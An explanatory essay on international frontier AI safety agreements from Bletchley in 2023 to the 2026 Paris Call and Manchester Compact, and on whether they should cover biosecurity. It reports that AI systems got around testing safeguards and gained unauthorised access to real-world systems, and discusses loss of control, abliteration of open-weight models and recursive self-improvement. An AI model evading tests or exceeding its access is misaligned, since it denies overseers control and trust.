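# International agreements on frontier AI safety and whether they should cover biosecurity

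## Frontier AI, international agreements and what scope means

International agreements on frontier AI safety are promises that governments, and increasingly AI companies, make to one another about how to develop, test and control the most capable AI systems. The best-known series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text. Governments and companies have since added pledges on testing models, reporting incidents and checking that signatories keep their promises. Most of these pledges concern AI models and the firms that build them. Supporters of such agreements disagree about whether they should also cover laboratories, the trade in synthetic DNA, computer networks and weapons.

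### Frontier models and why their risks cross borders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model can therefore fall behind the frontier without changing if a rival releases a better one. The description also includes "specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities, which matters for biology.

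Lawmakers find it awkward to regulate a frontier that keeps moving, and the European Union chose a fixed number instead. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. In their opening statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by experts and companies, many of them Chinese, defines frontier AI by what it can do, including with the tools and permissions it has, and sets no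 threshold for size or computing power. A computing threshold is easy to check but goes out of date faster than a definition based on capability, which requires someone to measure what a model can do.

Neither approach deals with the catastrophic risks that models behind the frontier may pose in the future. The California Legislature noted this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier developers. A model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability when a stronger model comes out.

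The risks cross borders partly because a company may train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others, and a user in one of those may harm people in yet another. Open-weight models are the clearest example, because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that a model has learned in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that governments initiated at Bletchley, point out that developers cannot recall such a model once they have released it, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. If one country allows a release, other countries therefore cannot undo it.

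Models that stay on their developers' own computers can also cause trouble abroad if they have internet access. In September 2026, the President of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement says that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

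Competition is another reason for governments to act jointly. A government that requires its companies to run slow, costly tests may worry that companies elsewhere will skip them and pull ahead. If several governments reason this way, each has an incentive to cut precautions, which Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom. An agreement helps only if its members believe the others are complying.

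### Misuse, loss of control and capability thresholds

Misuse means a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop. The Bletchley countries made roughly this distinction when they separated "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control".

Some researchers reserve the second term for something much more severe. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. They judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but their evidence stopped before December 2025 and so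 predates the intrusions that the leaders described in September 2026. Those leaders did not allege that anyone had permanently lost control of a system, so the intrusions fit, at most, the broader definition.

The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters in drafting because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer can restrict access, train the model to refuse certain requests and guard the weights against theft. Loss of control calls for containment, monitoring and a reliable off switch, all of which are needed earlier. A model still in training has no customers who could misuse it, but it may already be acting in ways its developer did not intend. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers accordingly committed to shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use. The two categories can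 overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control.

Negotiators also group risks by field. The abbreviation CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials, appears often. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires developers who follow it to assess four risks in every case: CBRN threats, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation.

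Drafters often tie obligations to a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards or a joint response are due. The developer commits in advance to what it will do if its model reaches that level. Bengio and colleagues describe a case from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 and could neither confirm nor rule out that it had reached the company's threshold for CBRN weapons. Anthropic released the model under the stricter safeguards. A threshold can thus take effect before anyone has proof that a model has crossed it, provided that the developer chooses to apply the safeguards despite the uncertainty. Another company with the same test results could have decided differently, which is one argument for setting thresholds jointly. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed to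 work on shared thresholds at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The forms an agreement can take

A declaration is a signed political text that is not binding in international law. The Bletchley and Paris texts are both declarations. Governments can negotiate one in weeks and sign it without their parliaments' approval, which helps to explain why there are so many. A government that ignores a declaration it signed may be embarrassed, but other governments cannot enforce the declaration in court.

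Company commitments are promises made by AI developers themselves. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere pledged not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations joined later. These commitments reach the people who train the models, but the companies themselves decide whether they have reduced a risk "sufficiently".

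Technical standards are narrower and more practical. They set out how to do something, such as securing a model against tampering, in enough detail that an outsider can check whether a firm has done it. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and was intended as the basis for a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Standards are usually voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them. The EU code is also voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations apply to developers of the most advanced models whether or not they sign it, and following the code is one way to meet those obligations.

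A bilateral channel is a standing line of contact between two governments, which they can use to exchange warnings or test results, or to discuss limits. Its advantage is privacy, since a government may tell one rival what it would not tell thirty countries. That privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the channel achieves anything.

The strongest form of agreement is a binding treaty, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. It creates duties under international law for the states that join it. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, and states tend to seek narrower commitments when they expect to be held to them.

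Whatever its form, an agreement needs someone to do the technical work. AI security institutes, called AI safety institutes in some countries, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They need not be regulators. The British institute has no regulation to enforce, but it has still hired specialists from the leading AI companies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links these institutes, and the Paris signatories want it to help make test results comparable between countries.

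Verification is how one party checks that another keeps its commitments. The World Internet Conference paper describes the aim as being able to check, compare and track safety commitments over time. Verification was among the weaker areas in its survey of 24 countries.

### Three questions that fix the scope

The scope of an agreement consists of whom it binds, what objects it covers, and which dangers it addresses. An agreement's form does not determine its scope, so a declaration can be much broader than a treaty.

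When a state signs an international agreement, it takes on duties itself, but the companies on its territory take on none until the state passes a law or persuades them. A company's signature commits only that company. Both governments and developers signed the Paris Declaration, which narrows the gap between state and company duties for the developers that signed, but it creates no duties for firms that manufacture DNA.

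Objects are the things the rules apply to, such as models, the chips that train them, laboratories and DNA orders. Specialised biological AI tools are a hard case because a few words in a definition can decide whether an agreement covers them. Researchers train these tools on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins, and some can help design toxins or viruses. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. An agreement about general-purpose chatbots would miss most of them. The Bletchley wording, with its clause on narrow AI, could include them, and so could the World Internet Conference definition, which extends to the frontier in "specialized domains".

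California's frontier AI law is a useful example of how to define dangers because its drafters had to be exact. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such risks include a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or evading its developer's control. The law excludes risks from information that is already public, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The World Internet Conference paper excludes the whole field of military AI, though it calls it an important part of the subject.

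### Biology as a danger from AI, and biosecurity as a subject of its own

The differences between the three questions are clearest in biology. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, and the skill and equipment to make it work. AI models help most directly with the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, did better than 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. This ability is dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. The same advice could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker fix a failed experiment.

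An attacker would have to get the physical materials for a pathogen from a source other than the AI model. Bengio and colleagues judge that ordering synthetic DNA from commercial manufacturers is probably the most straightforward route to a modified pathogen, and it doesn't require an infectious sample. This is why there is interest in synthesis screening, in which makers of DNA and RNA check what is being ordered and who is ordering it.

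An agreement can address biological risks from AI in two ways. It can require AI developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if it does. Biology is then covered only as one danger arising from AI, alongside cyberattacks or loss of control, and the agreement still regulates developers and their models. Alternatively, an agreement can regulate DNA orders, laboratories and pathogen data. This changes who has duties, what is regulated and which danger is addressed, so biosecurity becomes a subject of its own.

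The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) uses "biosafety" for measures against unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, and "biosecurity" for measures against theft, misuse and deliberate release. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines biosecurity more broadly, including diagnostics and vaccines against natural outbreaks. The narrower sense is more useful for agreements about deliberate harm, because the broader one may unintentionally extend them to public health as a whole.

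One way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart is to ask whether they apply when no AI is involved. If a technician steals a virus sample from a poorly guarded laboratory, this breaks rules on laboratories but not a duty to test models. Rules on pathogen data can be of either kind. A rule that forbids developers to train models on certain viral sequences is still about AI, but one that requires public databases to restrict access to those sequences also binds biologists who may never have used a language model.

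The first kind of provision is already common. The EU code, the California law, the Seoul statement and the Paris Declaration all treat help with biological weapons as a danger that AI models may pose. The dispute is about the second kind. The Paris signatories promised to focus on misuse in the CBRN field but included nothing on DNA orders or laboratories.

Imagine that a group of governments and AI companies drafts an agreement to keep AI from helping anyone to start a pandemic. They could write it narrowly or widely:

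| Question | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The signatory governments and the developers of frontier models | The same parties, plus makers of DNA and RNA, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and operators of pathogen databases |
| What objects does it cover? | Frontier models, before and after release | Frontier models, specialised biological AI tools, DNA and RNA orders, pathogen samples and pathogen data |
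| Which dangers count? | A model gives someone substantial help towards a biological weapon | Anyone deliberately misuses biology, with or without AI, including by theft from a laboratory |

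## What summits and declarations have promised since 2023

Nearly all the international texts on frontier AI since 2023 are declarations or voluntary pledges. Their wording matters because a government that only recognises the importance of doing something, without committing to do it by a certain date, cannot visibly fail. The early texts contained few dated commitments, and by early 2026 the summits had moved from the dangers of AI towards sharing its benefits. In the autumn of 2026 governments returned to the dangers and issued three new texts in nine weeks.

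### How a meeting becomes a text

The government that hosts a summit usually writes the first draft of the declaration and sends it to the other governments some weeks ahead. Their officials propose changes until everyone can accept the wording or time runs out. Leaders often have little left to decide when they arrive. The signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which its French host calls the Paris Call, credited "today's discussions" with revealing three areas of consensus. But the Élysée, the French president's office, published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that evening, so officials had probably settled most of it before the meeting began.

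The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the G20, which adds China, India, Russia, Brazil and other large economies, normally issue texts by consensus. One reluctant government can therefore weaken a clause or keep it out. A host can avoid this by inviting governments and companies to sign individually, as France did in November 2026, so that those who object can stay out without changing the text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussion although the United States did not sign. President Emmanuel Macron nevertheless wrote afterwards that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone.

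Because signatories sign individually, others can also join later. The first published lists were shorter, but two weeks after the Paris meeting, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, according to a United Nations news report carried by allAfrica (2026).

The verbs in these texts fall roughly into four groups. "Commit", "agree" and "resolve" introduce promises about what the signers will do. "Recognise", "acknowledge" and "affirm" introduce opinions. "Encourage", "urge" and "call for" introduce requests, usually to somebody else. "Explore" introduces a promise to consider something. None of these verbs creates a legal duty; treaty drafters normally use "shall" for that.

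A promise can be weak even if it uses a strong verb such as "commits". A company that commits to "working on" a plan can meet that commitment by holding one meeting, and a phrase such as "where appropriate" lets the company decide when its promise applies. A useful test of each clause is whether an outsider could tell, a year later, if the signer had done what it promised.

### From safety to access, 2023 to early 2026

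The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, which G7 leaders began at their summit in Japan that May. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release, reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, securing them against theft, watching for misuse, and giving priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education. The leaders called on companies to follow the code and left each country free to regulate in its own way.

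The Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, had a narrower focus. It opens with the opportunities of AI, but most of it concerns safety and the risks of frontier models. The countries affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open, as appropriate to the context, about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but neither statement obliges developers to do anything.

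For their own part, governments mostly promised to study the risks and keep talking. They said they would identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop domestic policies that might differ by country. These commitments were modest, but governments followed through on some of them. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues grew out of the Bletchley summit, and governments met again the following year.

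At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders broadened their aim by describing safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, which put economic opportunity and access on the same level as safety. Companies made a more specific promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each developer pledged to assess the severe risks a model could pose throughout its life, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep the model below them. If it cannot do so, it pledged not to develop or deploy the model.

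Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework covering severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Companies could leave out details that would increase the risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Anyone could still check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. The weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds.

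France named its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thanked Macron in its recommendations for the "clear focus on Action". The summit's final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and its signatories prioritized access for poorer countries, competition between firms, the future of work and AI's energy use. The statement listed safety as one of several desirable qualities, along with openness and transparency, and the governments set no new limits on frontier models.

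India went further in the same direction when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Secure and trusted AI was one of the declaration's seven themes, which also included access to AI resources, skills, science and economic growth. A voluntary charter dealt with widening access to the basic means of building AI. Frontier companies separately pledged to share anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Both pledges are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

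A likely reason for the drift is that the summits grew. Most of the countries that joined have no frontier developers, and they would gain more from cheap access to AI than from rules for AI developers in California or Hangzhou. Hosts also choose the agenda, and both France and India wanted investment.

### Evian, the G20 and the Call for Control

The G7 held a meeting on AI in Evian, France, in 2026. The Paris signatories later said their declaration built on that meeting, the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments.

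The G20's innovation ministers instead stressed national sovereignty in their statement of 2 September. Governments generally use such language to keep the right to decide how to regulate AI at home. That position does not rule out cooperation on standards, but it is hard to combine with common limits or foreign inspectors. The statement matters because Britain wants to negotiate its own AI agreement in the G20.

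Less than three weeks later, on 21 September, a group of leaders responded to the recent intrusions by AI systems with the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and made three demands, each to a different party.

The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They did not promise to pass laws that would make testing compulsory.

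The second demand is that governments and regional organisations "further develop and coordinate" common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The signers lead governments, so they could have committed to these steps, at least for their own countries, but they chose to call for them instead.

The Call's last recommendation is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is the most ambitious idea in the Call, but it has the weakest verb, since governments could do what the leaders asked without ever creating the institution.

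The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains no deadline for any of the three and remains open for other leaders to endorse. The leaders also kept part of the New Delhi agenda, since they wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to the benefits of AI.

The Call came at the start of a week when much of the diplomacy in New York concerned AI. The UN Security Council met on the subject on 23 September, and the same day Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

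### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call came seven weeks after the Call for Control. Unlike the earlier call, it was signed by companies as well as governments, and in many clauses the signers make commitments of their own. The text is organised around three "strategic commitments", on evaluating models, responsibility, and sharing information. In the wording published by the Government of the Netherlands, each includes both firm and soft clauses.

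| Subject | What signers commit or agree to do | What they recognise, acknowledge or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | Existing networks "can play" a role in making results comparable; the repository "could" hold test methods, risk assessments and results |
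| Responsibility | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build in ways to shut models down | The law needs to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders; removing a model's safeguards is a risk; internal monitoring and reporting lines are important |
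| Sharing information | Share information, report, and take part in early warning; governments offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | There is value in common categories for incidents, in timely reports, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The promise to publish findings is among the easiest to check. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether there is a public repository with results in a common format. Its contents are less certain, because the signers decide which of their findings are too sensitive to include. The promise of a common framework is vaguer. The signers did not name anyone to write it, and it could be a new standard or a list of existing documents.

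All signers commit to strict compliance with safety standards and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A few lines later, the developers make a weaker commitment to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". If a government quoted the first clause to get evaluators into a company that didn't want them, the company would presumably rely on the weaker wording.

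The promise of strict compliance also depends on national authorities, because it applies to standards they have established or recognised. In the EU, the AI Act supplies some of the content of these standards, but in a country without rules for frontier models, the promise has little effect until the government adopts some.

Governments recognised the need for clear liability law when AI causes large-scale damage, including in another country, but did not say who should pay. The clause is meant both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. These aims could lead to different laws, because victims would want developers to be liable for a wide range of harms and developers would want to know where their liability ends.

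The clause on removing safeguards from open-weight models mentions "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers acknowledged this risk and said it was important to address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but none promised a particular remedy. This may be because some of the signatories, such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish open-weight models themselves.

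The wording on cooperation over incidents is the softest. The signers recognised the value of exploring whether a mechanism for it would help "and what its scope could be", but they did not agree to create one or even to explore one. The promise to whistleblowers is much firmer. Governments committed to offer channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds, without fear of retaliation.

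No clause has a deadline, though the signers wrote of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". They also tied safety to economic use more closely than the Bletchley countries had. They said they aimed to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", because they expected people and firms to use AI more widely if they trust it. This combined the safety agenda of 2023 with the economic agenda of 2025, and probably made the text easier for companies to sign.

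### CeSIA's criticism and the reply to it

The French AI safety group CeSIA argued that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc, who also notes that it sets no shared risk limits that signatories must not exceed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is a campaign for such limits. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do or be used for, with ways to enforce these bans.

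On 24 September 2026, CeSIA joined two other organisations in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement. The Paris signatories mentioned risks from "growing autonomy" and loss of control, but set no limit on self-improvement.

Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. The Paris Call requires the developer to disclose the risk, be able to shut the model down, and obey its national authorities if they forbid such a release. If they do not forbid it, the developer can publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any clause. The older Seoul commitments might prevent the release, but only if the developer had set its own threshold low enough.

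The best reply is that others can add enforcement later. In a video message to the UN's summit in Barbados on 23 November, Macron argued that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets, according to allAfrica. A company that wanted customers in the signatory countries would then have to accept the principles even if its own government had not signed. This would be a real sanction that could reach American and Chinese developers. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made a similar point from the buyer's side, saying that her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency and that this should be "a condition of the sale".

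Conditional market access is a credible tool, since the EU already uses it for many products. But the Paris Call does not include it. Market access also would not solve CeSIA's main problem. If companies only have to agree to the principles, they can agree to support outside testing "where appropriate", gain access and carry on as before. Governments would still have to decide what a model must not be able to do.

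A second possible reply is that governments need common measurements before they can agree on limits. A common threshold means little if two institutes test the same model for help with weapons and get different results. This reply has some merit, and it makes the promise of a common evaluation framework more valuable than it looks. But governments had already agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds, and two and a half years later the text signed in Paris did not include one. CeSIA's criticism of that text seems right. Whether it will still apply in a few years depends on whether the signatories turn the Call into law or into conditions for selling AI.

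### The United Nations and the Bridgetown summit

The summits and calls described so far involved whichever countries the organisers could persuade to take part. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies meant for all UN members, though neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and report every year, without prescribing policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026, is a meeting where governments and others discuss such findings.

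Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He wanted members to use both to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards that those risks require. According to allAfrica, Guterres noted that 111 of the countries in the first Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

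The Panel published a brief on building AI capacity the day before the Bridgetown summit. It recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages of Africa and the Caribbean. Access and safety are hard to separate here, because a safeguard that developers have tested mainly in English may fail in a Caribbean creole, and the Caribbean needs its own staff and computers to check.

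The UN and Barbados held the summit on 23 November to narrow the gap between the risks of AI and many countries' ability to deal with them. It ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which mainly asked for money. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but the article gives no sums or dates. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

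Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne saw a direct link with September and said the summit had heeded the Call for Control. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but should spread faster, especially in the Global South.

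At the close of the summit, Guterres separately asked member states for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, and basic transparency requirements. Countries would also need independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and some would need support to put the framework into practice. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the summit, quotes him as saying that there is no single model for managing AI risks, and that comparable evaluations and common terms would help countries work together.

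allAfrica quotes Guterres's call from Bridgetown for members to "begin discussions" on a framework, but Xinhua and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he urged them to develop it within a year. The two accounts are compatible if he wanted talks to start now and finish by November 2027. Governments could easily start talks, but finishing them in a year would be unusually fast for the UN, especially on a framework with independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press for the deadline, and no government is obliged to meet it.

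### The Manchester Compact and the letter behind it

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. By early November 2026 it wanted to bring international AI standards to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and described it to a parliamentary committee.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants agreement:

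- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the reach of "bad actors".

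These items describe a desirable state of affairs and do not yet assign duties to anyone. "Independent experts can check" could mean that a company has to open its systems to a foreign institute, or only that it hires an auditor. Misuse is mentioned only briefly, at the end of the fourth item, in a sentence that also covers the benefits of AI. The proposal has no signatories so far, so the only commitments to assess are Britain's. Burnham committed to putting AI at the top of the G20 agenda and said he was opening up the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries.

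The timetable is more definite than the content. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants agreement on the compact during 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. Guterres's year ends at about the time of that summit.

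The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call. A compact with both would include the home countries of most frontier developers. Companies from both countries signed the Seoul commitments, but no agreement between governments since Bletchley has included both and focused as closely on safety. However, the G20 works by consensus, and its ministers had stressed national sovereignty three months earlier, so Britain may have to accept softer wording to get agreement. It could instead invite willing countries to sign a stronger text, as France did, but it would then lose the forum's main advantage, which is the participation of both the United States and China.

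Burnham's case for urgency rests on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Writing about AI companies' growing use of their own models to develop the next ones, they said the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham read the committee their conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

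ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, gives some of the figures behind the concern. OpenAI reports that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reports that AI models lead 26% of its research and development while people supervise, compared with less than 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before. The first two figures come from the companies themselves, which define what counts as a day of agent work or as leading a project. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in nine months or so is too large for definitions alone to explain easily.

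The AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* on the mechanism on the same day as the letter. The primer explains that the work can form a loop, in which better models do more of the research and the results go into building still better models. If this loop speeds up, dual-use abilities such as those for cyberattacks or biological misuse could arrive sooner, leaving less time to measure them and develop safeguards. The primer also notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

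De Zoete and Burnikell were blunter about the safeguards, writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute is part of the British government, and Burnham asked it to publish the letter on the day he announced his plan, so the letter served his policy. But De Zoete and Burnikell stated their uncertainty openly, and METR's estimate supports their central claim that AI development is accelerating.

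If they are right, an agreement about testing models before release would come too late, because companies use the models that matter most for self-improvement internally before any customer sees them. Of the promises so far, the Paris developers' commitment to shutdown mechanisms during training and internal use comes closest to addressing this. Burnham's second guardrail could go further if it required developers to tell governments how much of their research is done by AI systems and how quickly that share is growing.

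## Which states and companies take part

A rule on companies' internal use of models achieves little unless the companies with the strongest models accept it. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but neither was on the first published lists of signatories to the two safety texts that governments opened for signature in autumn 2026. No companies signed the Bletchley Declaration, but in 2026 some of the largest signed alongside presidents and prime ministers.

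| Party | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Call for Control, list of 21 September 2026 | Paris Call, list of 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the President of the European Commission | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
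| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as host |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Other states | 23 | 23 | 20, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone |
| Leading AI companies | Governments only | 16 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made separate commitments | Governments only | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta |

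### Lists that changed within days

Six states had signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) when it appeared on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies had also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and advocacy groups had signed too, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation.

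On 10 November the Government of the Netherlands published an updated list that added three states (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and omitted one company, the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch government gave no reason for the omission. The company may have withdrawn, or an official may have made a mistake while updating the names.

The wording changed too. In the Canadian version, the signatories want quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The versions from the Élysée and the Dutch government add verification, which is arguably the most demanding of the four.

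Macron later counted 18 heads of state and government, twice the number of states on the Dutch list, but a count of leaders can exceed a count of countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the press release that launched the Call for Control, reports 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland supplied two of the 22, its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The next day, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21.

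Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that France had still not signed the Call for Control, but said this did not mean France opposed it. On the same day, the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) placed France in an emerging alliance with Canada and Norway. Both accounts can be right, with France part of the coalition but not among the Call's first signatories. Macron had discussed AI regulation with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, on the French islands off Newfoundland, and his government had asked the Security Council to take up AI. France may have preferred to wait and sign the text it was about to host.

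The coalition came together informally. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Journal that he had texted Carney about the plan and that Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." A leader who joins that quickly by text message has probably not asked ministries what the promise would involve.

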